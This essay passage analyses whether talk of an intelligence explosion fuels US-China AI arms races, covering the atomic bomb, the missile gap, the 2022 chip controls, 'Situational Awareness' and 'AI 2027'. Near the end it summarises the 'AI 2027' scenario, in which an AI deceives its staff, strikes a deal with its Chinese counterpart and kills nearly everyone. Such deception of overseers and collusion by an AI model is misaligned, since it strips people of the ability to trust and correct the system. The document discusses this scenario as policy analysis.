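Halting publication can also reveal a secret project. Ord reports that the Soviets inferred an American bomb project in 1940, when the names of prominent physicists began to disappear from journals. In the better-known version, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the military, looked for reactions to his own work on fission early in 1942, found that Western papers on the subject had stopped, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. The dates are hard to reconcile unless more than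 one person drew this conclusion.

Stalin had other sources besides Flyorov's clever inference. The Department of Energy's account of the MAUD report suggests that Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb from internal British discussions of it in 1941. Stalin authorised a project in 1942, but a year later it still had only about 20 scientists. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) recounts that he expanded it massively after Hiroshima. Ord explains that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could be built, because a government that doubted this might not want to risk a fortune finding out. Censorship could not protect that secret after the United States had used the weapon.

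Szilard lobbied his own government while keeping quiet towards rivals, so his campaign is little evidence of what happens when researchers keep quiet in public, which defenders of intelligence explosion talk consider the riskier course. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted governments to be open with each other. According to History News Network, he tried in 1944 to persuade Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb and negotiate its control with him, but they didn't take his advice. Windows on Theory considers Bohr vindicated, since secrecy didn't prevent the arms race. It is less clear that openness would have prevented it. Stalin's spies were already telling him a good deal, so the offer would have given away little, but he might have taken the information and continued his own bomb programme.

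### Why international control failed

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not come to dominate the world, partly because it had very few bombs at first, so the bomb fell short of Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage. People who think AI could provide such an advantage can reply that a superintelligence could increase its own power much faster than a factory could produce plutonium.

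In October 1945, President Harry Truman told Congress that the hope of civilisation lay in international arrangements to renounce the bomb if possible (Cirincione, 2005, *Lessons Lost*). The following March, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He opened by describing the choice as one "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*). This was an attempt at macrosecuritization on behalf of all humanity.

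According to the Center for American Progress, Baruch's plan would have had the authority own and control everything from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The United States would give up its bombs once it was sure that no other state could build any. Baruch also wanted violators to face punishments that no great power could veto. The plan, which failed within months, would therefore have required the Soviet Union, the weaker side, to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their weapons.

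Matthew Rendall offers a different explanation in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. According to his summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's survival. Leading scientists and many politicians thought it did, and some of them wanted a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. If Rendall is right, better terms would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe reviewed the same years in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) and found that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, though it may be "tenuous and cynical".

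Rendall then asks why nobody got rid of the weapons later, when the danger was more widely accepted. By that time armies, alliances and budgets depended on them. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before people know how harmful it is, and by the time they know, society depends on it. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. People alive today get most of that benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war might well kill them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seems distant and they can't do anything about it.

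In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov put more of the blame on the system of sovereign states, which they think inclines policymakers to "eternalize" such threats, or treat them as permanent. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who thinks a danger is permanent has little reason to make large sacrifices to end it.

This history complicates the claim that talk of an intelligence explosion fuels arms races and securitization. The scientists' warning about a German bomb had succeeded by 1942, but a later warning about the danger to everyone failed in 1946. According to Rendall, the later warning failed because too few powerful people believed it, so toning it down would not have helped.

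Rendall thinks the same pattern may "possibly" apply to AI. One objection is that nuclear danger lasts as long as the weapons exist, whereas the danger from superintelligence might end once people learn to control it. Rendall answers that control may be a long, messy process and may not last once achieved. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top one, and climbing one more can look sensible every time.

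### The missile gap

American experts and officials soon raised another alarm. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead between continents. A month later the Gaither committee, an expert panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon threaten American bombers on the ground, and called for much higher spending. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Army and Navy analysts disagreed, to little effect, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

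By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the missile gap was in America's favour. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, but Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, counts four Soviet missiles and about forty American ones in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. What mattered most to Ellsberg was that the Soviets had evidently chosen not to build the force they could have built, which undermined his belief that they were preparing to conquer the world.

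The United States certainly took up the idea of a missile gap and spent money on missiles. It is less clear whether it would have spent the money anyway, because Eisenhower had made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The supposed gap probably affected how many missiles the country built and how fast. The build-up continued after the supposed gap disappeared. By the late 1960s the country had about a thousand land-based missiles, which suggests that the programme no longer depended on the fear that had sped it up.

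The physicists of 1939 and the missile analysts of 1957 warned of weapons that could be built, but they misjudged how hard their rivals were racing to build them, which is the last of the four assumptions behind the case for a race.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Only a government could build an atomic bomb in the 1940s, so scientists who wanted one had to persuade a president. Companies are building advanced AI with private money and would be doing so even if no official had ever heard of an intelligence explosion. Ord, writing in 2022, expected this difference and hoped that without a world war the arms-race dynamic would be absent too. Because of this difference, a warning today has less influence over whether advanced AI gets built, but it may still affect whether governments treat AI as a weapon and how much secrecy they impose.

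The bomb also had a clear physical test. The first explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, proved to everyone who knew of it that the weapon worked, and satellites could later count missiles. No comparable test would show that a country had gained a decisive advantage through AI, or that its rival was years behind. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years before photographs disproved it. A mistaken belief in an AI gap could last longer, because there may be nothing to photograph that would disprove it.

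Finally, nobody was selling atomic bombs, so when the war ended the American government could decide the size of the programme without upsetting any customers. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that treating nuclear technology as military first has been disastrous for mankind. AI reached the public as a commercial product, which gives many people a reason to resist both military control and a halt. Even if a government learned that its rival had stopped, it would still have to deal with its own companies.

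## The 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. If talk of an intelligence explosion fuels arms races, states would be expected to deny technology to their rivals, and critics have since attributed the controls to a belief that whoever reached AGI first would dominate everyone else. But much of the evidence for this belief dates from after the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it does not show that officials held the belief when they imposed the controls.

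### What the rules restricted

In letters that became public on 1 September, the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia and AMD, which design the leading AI chips, from selling their best ones to China. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, this partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, explained the limits at an event on 30 September, transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). The limits combined a chip's computing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so they covered chips that work well in large numbers.

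The full policy appeared a week later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now required a licence to send China any chip above a certain performance or any computer containing one. Officials would refuse most applications by default. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer, and it covered some goods made abroad with American technology. Americans needed a licence to help produce advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

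The equipment controls took effect immediately. The bureau skipped the usual advance public comment period because it considered the matter urgent. This is a mild example of the exceptional procedure that securitization theory predicts. Transformer lists model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, among the items controlled, but the bureau's summary does not mention them.

### The reasons officials gave

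The bureau justified the rule mainly by what China's government could do with the chips, including designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speeding up military decisions, jamming enemy radar and monitoring citizens. It also argued that China deliberately removes the barriers between civilian and military research, which makes it harder to tell which goods are meant for military use. The bureau described AI as one of the things that advanced computers make possible and noted that China intended to lead the world in it by 2030. Its stated reasons did not include AGI or a decisive advantage.

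On 16 September, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had announced a more ambitious aim. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced logic and memory chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This sounds like a belief that the winner will take everything, which would give a government no reason to settle for a modest lead.

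The rest of the speech makes that reading less likely. Sullivan grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum computing as one of three important families of technology. The other two were biotechnology and clean energy. He didn't mention AGI. As evidence that export controls work, he said that sanctions on Russia earlier that year had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers. He did compare the $52 billion CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chipmaking, to the Manhattan Project, but only to point out that the Act cost more.

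When the moderator asked about the Nvidia letters, Chhabra said the government was worried about what some countries might do with the chips in modelling and in large language models, "but obviously, weapons development as well". At least one senior official was thinking about language models two months before ChatGPT was released, though he didn't explain what he feared from them. His account of how officials chose what to restrict doesn't depend on a theory of AGI. He said they looked for technologies that would take a rival years to copy, and chipmaking machines were an obvious case.

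Public statements are imperfect evidence of officials' motives for the controls. In 2022, nuclear weapons and surveillance were much easier to explain to Congress and allies than superintelligence, so an official who worried about all three might have mentioned only the first two.

### Who had heard the argument by 2022

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a congressional advisory body led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. Transformer describes its influence as lasting. The commission called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which the government restricted the following year. Sullivan gave his September 2022 speech at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt set up to continue the commission's work.

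The commission wanted the United States to compete hard with China, but NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says that AI is not one breakthrough and that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". It borrows Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields", which suggests a long contest over many uses. The commission also wanted to limit the damage to trade. In the *South China Morning Post*, Xu Klein quoted the report's view that the country could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". The report probably helped to put chipmaking equipment on the agenda, but it argued for doing so on the grounds of ordinary rivalry.

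The careers of the people involved give more reason to suspect that ideas about AGI mattered. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked for the NSCAI and had earlier researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others were Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

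These connections existed before October 2022, so they could have affected the rule. Bostrom ran the Oxford institute, so Matheny almost certainly knew his idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but that doesn't show he acted on it. Someone worried about human extinction might want China to have fewer chips so that the United States wins, so that fewer developers are racing, or for the same military reasons as everyone else. Roosevelt's response to Einstein's letter can be traced through meetings and replies, but Transformer quotes nothing comparable from 2022 in which any of the three men connects chips with AGI.

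Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded both CSET and RAND. It also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. These grants probably gave people who took AGI seriously better access to government, but they do not show what those people advised. RAND, for example, later published the game described above, in which restraint can be the better choice.

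Transformer discloses a conflict of interest. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also supports the centre where the article's author works. This could bias the article in either direction, because a publication might want to play down its funder's part in an arms race or might overestimate its funder's influence in Washington. The article also draws on a study of the industry's race narrative co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped formulate the charge in 2018, so it is not an independent check on that charge.

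### What officials believed after ChatGPT

Transformer says that concern about AGI partly motivated the wish to contain China, but its own chronology places the strongest beliefs about AGI after the rule. It reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT was released. Washington policy circles then adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that takeoff would be fast and that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

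The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the change earlier. In its account, officials and experts in 2021 and 2022 first worried about the misuse of AI in general, then came to fear that China might reach AGI first, and this led to the October controls. This sequence would support the charge much better, but the officials' public statements from the time don't confirm it, except possibly Chhabra's passing mention of language models.

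Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) was published in the last days of Biden's presidency, after its reporters had interviewed Sullivan and spoken privately with other senior officials. They wrote that the administration, whatever it said in public, had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", and that nothing else mattered. They gave this as the reason for the chip controls.

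This is good evidence that the administration cared a great deal about staying ahead. It is weaker evidence about the 2022 rule, because the reporters were paraphrasing officials' private remarks and published more than two years after the bureau issued it. After two years of thinking about ChatGPT, officials may remember the earlier decision as part of the same plan. The article also never uses the term AGI, and a government could want to land the first "AI punch" to get better weapons or a stronger economy.

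Axios predicted that the race would not have one winner. If one country made a huge advance, others would soon match it through their own research or by hacking and spying, as the Soviet Union had matched the atomic bomb. This is nearly the opposite of expecting one country to gain a decisive advantage. Sullivan wanted the United States to beat China and also to work with its leader, Xi Jinping, on a global framework for AI.

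The testimony fits the later controls better. In December 2024, according to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, the bureau extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly to AI chips. Axios mentions further controls in Biden's final days. By then officials had heard the argument about AGI, and if Transformer is right, some had accepted it.

Analysts have since attributed the same purpose to the whole policy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always more about advanced AI, which needs enormous numbers of semiconductors, than about semiconductors themselves. That may be true, but a government can want to hold back a rival's AI without believing that anyone will win outright. Asked in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* what policymakers should focus on in 2025, Chhabra talked about how long the United States and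 its allies could control chipmaking technology before China learned to make its own.

### A rivalry older than language models

The United States was already denying advanced computing to China for military reasons seven years before the 2022 rule. The rule tightened limits on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Bureau of Industry and Security's blacklist. The bureau had added four of them in February 2015, before ChatGPT or its predecessors existed, because of supercomputers it believed China was using for work on nuclear explosives. It added five more in 2019 over very fast computers with military connections, and seven in April 2021 for helping to modernise China's armed forces.

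In 2018, four years before the October rule, Congress passed the first permanent law on export controls since the Cold War, as Freethink notes. Miller wrote in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) that significant controls on chips for China went back "over half a decade". The bureau's press release on the October rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), said the rule built on earlier policies.

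The wider US-China relationship had also broken down before Biden took office in January 2021, when Chivvis and Hsia (2026) describe it as in "free fall". A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion traces the change to the first Trump administration, whose 2017 and 2018 strategy documents treated China as the only country able to displace the United States. The speaker regards Biden's policy as largely a continuation. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress cheered the controls and Republicans wanted more. The controls would therefore have had plenty of support even without any concern about AGI.

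Officials were also worried about supply chains. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (July 2021), Sullivan warned of rivals who dominate critical supply chains and use them for coercion. This concern explains the CHIPS Act better than the export controls, because refusing to sell chips to China does not make America less dependent on foreign factories.

The older rivalry makes some new restriction in 2022 very likely, but it doesn't fully explain how broad the restriction was. The October rule covered a whole country rather than particular organisations, as the blacklist had, and Sullivan had just abandoned the old aim of staying only a couple of generations ahead. The bureau offered a partial explanation. It said its existing limits on Americans' help with foreign weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew they were helping, and China's mixing of civilian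 and military work made that harder to know. The rule may also have been broad because a few officials expected large-scale computing to matter much more than most of their colleagues did. They could have got that idea from the literature on AGI, or simply from watching language models improve after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Ideas about AGI may therefore have made the controls broader, but there would probably have been controls without them.

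### Selling the chips after all

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Sullivan, by then out of office, told the *New York Times* that "this decision is nuts". A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would not let its main rival buy the hardware for building it, so the decision suggests that the Trump administration did not expect this.

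Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Under the terms it describes, Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on those that passed through the United States on their way to China.

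Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That makes sense if the race is for customers, as Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had described it a few months earlier. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he defined the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. But if the race is for a decisive advantage, selling a chip to a Chinese company brings the rival closer to winning.

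The administration never agreed to sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, and the H200 was two generations behind the company's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In effect, the administration had returned to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan abandoned in 2022. That policy is reasonable in a commercial and military rivalry, but it is risky in a race for a decisive advantage, because a buyer can make up for older chips by using more of them.

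Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone received permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s. By November 2026, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. CSIS puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 in 2023 at roughly 25,000, so the stock in Hong Kong was about 24 times as large, though developers now use far more chips than they did for GPT-4.

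Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported deliveries in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The numbers were low because Beijing limited imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, not because of American caution.

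Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. It would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what such chips cost, so either Nvidia recorded most of its sales of those chips at another time or the estimate is too high.

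American officials also don't seem to have checked buyers as carefully as they would if they believed the future of the world depended on it. The *New York Times* visited the listed address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews's summary. The company's owners had ties to an investment firm already under American restrictions.

None of this shows what Biden's officials believed in 2022, and US policymakers were divided even in 2026. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). On 16 November the administration itself moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access.

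Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the sales by arguing that critics' objections only make sense if superintelligence is close. It argues that AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau, so strict controls would shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. The plateau claim has not held up well. The essay also overstates how much the critics' case depends on superintelligence, since someone worried about nuclear weapons design and surveillance could oppose the sales even if AI never reached human level. But it is right that belief in an imminent superintelligence makes the case for withholding chips much stronger. If that belief had guided American policy in December 2025, Trump would have found it very hard to justify selling any H200s.

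## "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" in Washington

There is little evidence that the officials behind the 2022 chip controls had an intelligence explosion in mind. There is better evidence that two texts published after ChatGPT's release reached policymakers. "Situational Awareness", an essay from June 2024, forecast a government project to build AGI, and within six months a congressional commission recommended one. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had read a paper that was almost certainly "AI 2027", a scenario in which racing ends in human extinction. But the link between the essay and the commission is an inference, Vance already wanted to beat China when the scenario came out, and neither episode led to a known change in policy.

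### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. According to Aalborg University, which assigns his essay to students, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security. He published the essay, "Situational Awareness", on 4 June. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he had a financial interest in being believed.

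Aschenbrenner (2024) extended past trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI was likely by about 2027. He expected AI to then take over AI research. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he estimated vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year after AGI.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He thought a lead of a few months might decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives". This is securitizing language, and exceptional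 measures follow from it.

Aschenbrenner described those measures in *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government control. He compared letting a start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the US government to be in charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this had to mean nationalisation, since the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

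One of his reasons was political. A chief executive in command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and Aschenbrenner trusted laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusted company boards. (Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger in the government project itself.)

He also worried about theft. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. China could also steal a model's weights, which amount to a copy of the system. He doubted that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and having them work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information.

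*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would require, warns that data centres built from existing parts could contain hidden Chinese devices and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously. He thought commercial competition could push every company to rush through an intelligence explosion, while a country with a comfortable lead could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. A lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, would leave a reasonable margin for this. Secrecy was part of the plan because American precautions would no longer matter once another country had stolen the weights.

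This argument has some merit, since a leader in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. But the leader must know how large the gap is and be willing to let it shrink. Aschenbrenner's own example shows how hard it would be to give up part of a lead. Researchers get ambiguous safety results and consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion, and Aschenbrenner leaves open what the researchers should do.

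The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because it did not slow down even after the Americans learned how far behind Germany was.

A second problem is the security dilemma. If China responded to a merger of American companies by speeding up, the United States would have accepted the drawbacks of the merger without gaining a larger lead. Aschenbrenner could reply that China will steal or copy American work anyway, and that an industry split among several companies is easier to steal from. That is a reasonable argument for better security, but a company can protect its model weights without joining a national race.

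### A commission asks for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission stressed partnerships between government and business but did not propose a specific investment strategy.

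The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, in Obsolete the same day. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for evidence of this in the 793-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report did call the two countries "neck and neck", as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but the phrase referred to emerging technologies in general, with each country ahead in some.

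Lovely also found basic mistakes in the report, which referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. Its definition of AGI required systems to be at least as good as humans and also to surpass the best human minds at every task, so it was unclear what the programme would have to achieve. These errors suggest that the commission had not thought very hard about what it wanted the country to build, but they do not show that its recommendation was wrong.

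Lovely's evidence about China was weaker than his evidence about the report. He cited the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030 but set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the domestic industry, or about $190 billion by his reckoning. He also cited a forecast that the American AI market would be worth $224 billion in the same year. The Chinese target looks like an ambition for ordinary industrial growth, but the plan came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing.

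He compared the affair to the missile gap. The commission's case was weaker in one respect, because analysts in the 1950s had estimates of Soviet missiles, though wrong ones, while Lovely found no comparable analysis of a Chinese AGI effort.

In a comment that Lovely added to the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do if it won the race and had AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology or enjoy a year of faster growth before China caught up. Gwern suggested that the point of winning was hard to see if the United States was unwilling to resort to sabotage or air strikes. Aschenbrenner's partial answer was to use the time for safety research and better defences, and to enforce a ban on dangerous systems elsewhere. But enforcing that ban on China could well require the sabotage or air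 strikes Gwern listed.

Congress had not created the programme by the end of 2025. That November, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science, and also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it was not a project to build AGI.

### Where the commission got the idea

Many people assumed that the commission was following Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits his essay with making the idea of a national project mainstream and cites the commission's report. One commenter under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers work on AI safety, wrote that they had spent the day crying and that "we contributed". Another thought it might matter more that Ivanka Trump had shared the essay online, since her father cares so much about personal loyalty.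 She held no office at the time, so her post is evidence that the essay had reached the president-elect's family, but not that it had reached his government.

The timing and vocabulary are consistent with Aschenbrenner having influenced the commission. He had predicted that officials would soon be asking whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project", and five months later the commission said that they did. But the Manhattan Project is the first comparison many Americans make when they want a large technical programme, and Sullivan had used it for chip subsidies in 2022. Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters in the remarks quoted under *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That reason doesn't depend on AI theory and would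 apply just as well to older technologies such as steamships.

Aschenbrenner's influence on the commission is plausible but undocumented. If the commissioners did take the idea from him, they adopted the goal and left out most of his warnings, as critics of intelligence explosion talk would expect. He had written at length about how superintelligence could go wrong, while Lovely complained that the commission had no plan for controlling it.

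Similar language appeared in military publishing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for a philosophy of war that would let the "Free World" both win the race to AGI and avoid extinction. "Free World" recalls Aschenbrenner's chapter title, but the phrase was common during the Cold War, long before he used it.

### A scenario in which racing is fatal

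"AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. Its five authors included the blogger Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had earlier argued that even a slow takeoff could give someone a decisive advantage. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

In the "AI 2027" scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation makes the next one arrive sooner. China gathers its AI researchers and chips into one national effort and steals the weights of an OpenBrain model. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's latest system is doing most of the research, and staff find signs that it is deceiving them. With China only about two months behind, a committee of officials and company executives has to decide whether to keep using the system.

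The story then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps going because it fears losing to China. The AI wins people's trust, builds a robot economy and reaches a deal with its Chinese counterpart that serves the two AIs. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside experts and builds systems whose reasoning people can check. Humanity survives, though a very small group ends up with enormous power.

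Racing is the fatal choice in "AI 2027", so the scenario is hard to read as encouragement to race. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented it as a forecast, not a recommendation of either ending, and invited others to write scenarios that ended better. They clearly hoped that readers would take loss of control seriously and look for a way out before anyone faced the committee's choice.

But in the better ending, the United States can slow down partly because the government combines the computing power of American companies, which increases the country's lead. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan of using a lead to make time for safety. A hawkish official could finish the story believing that China will steal whatever it can and that only a country well ahead has time to be careful.

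### Vance's answer on a pause

Douthat (2025) discussed the scenario with Kokotajlo in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a *New York Times* podcast episode released on 15 May. His next guest was Vance, whom he met in Rome, where both had come for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV (Catholic News Agency, 2025).

In the transcript of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat mentioned that his last guest had been prophesying imminent doom from AI, and asked how much Vance worried about the technology. Vance said he was worried about teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, bank accounts that nobody can secure any more, and attacks on communications in space. Then he added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He never named "AI 2027", but it is hard to see what else he could have meant. This is better evidence of uptake than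 anything from 2022, since a sitting vice president said he had read the text.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and cited the arms race as a reason to doubt it. Vance answered, "I don't know". He worried that if the United States paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) did not, Americans might end up "all sort of enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

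Vance was describing what game theorists call a trust dilemma. He said he could not count on China. He did not say that the United States would gain by cheating on a pause, or that a pause would be a mistake if China joined it. Reliable inspections of Chinese data centres would address that worry. However, he also described defeat as enslavement, which raises the level of assurance he would need.

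Vance had read "AI 2027", yet he made much the same argument as its committee does just before it makes the fatal choice.

Vance may not have believed in the intelligence explosion. Asked about jobs, he said that there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and that AI would probably let truck drivers sleep more. Douthat pointed out that this was relatively slow change by the standards of current predictions, and Vance agreed. So the most senior known reader of "AI 2027" seems to have rejected its central forecast of a fast takeoff, but still feared China and accepted the race argument.

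Before "AI 2027" was published, Vance had already dismissed the industry's talk of existential risk as a lobbying tactic, according to GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*. In February 2025 he told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", as Reason's *Kelsey Piper* (2025) recounts. He told the broadcaster Glenn Beck, as TheBlaze reported, that America was perhaps one or two years ahead, that "six months is a lifetime" in AI, and that if China caught up, the United States might never have an edge again. With these views, he had reason to doubt a pause regardless of Kokotajlo's scenario.

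Readers of the scenario disagreed about what the interview meant. One wrote that if the scenario was meant to make people like Vance take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, and that Washington will always choose beating China over pausing. Another replied that American officials had been trying to beat China for more than a decade, so it was an achievement to have a vice president treat a pause as conceivable. The second reader is more convincing about causes, but the first has a point about presentation, because a scenario that puts China two months behind makes the disadvantage of stopping look about as large as it can.

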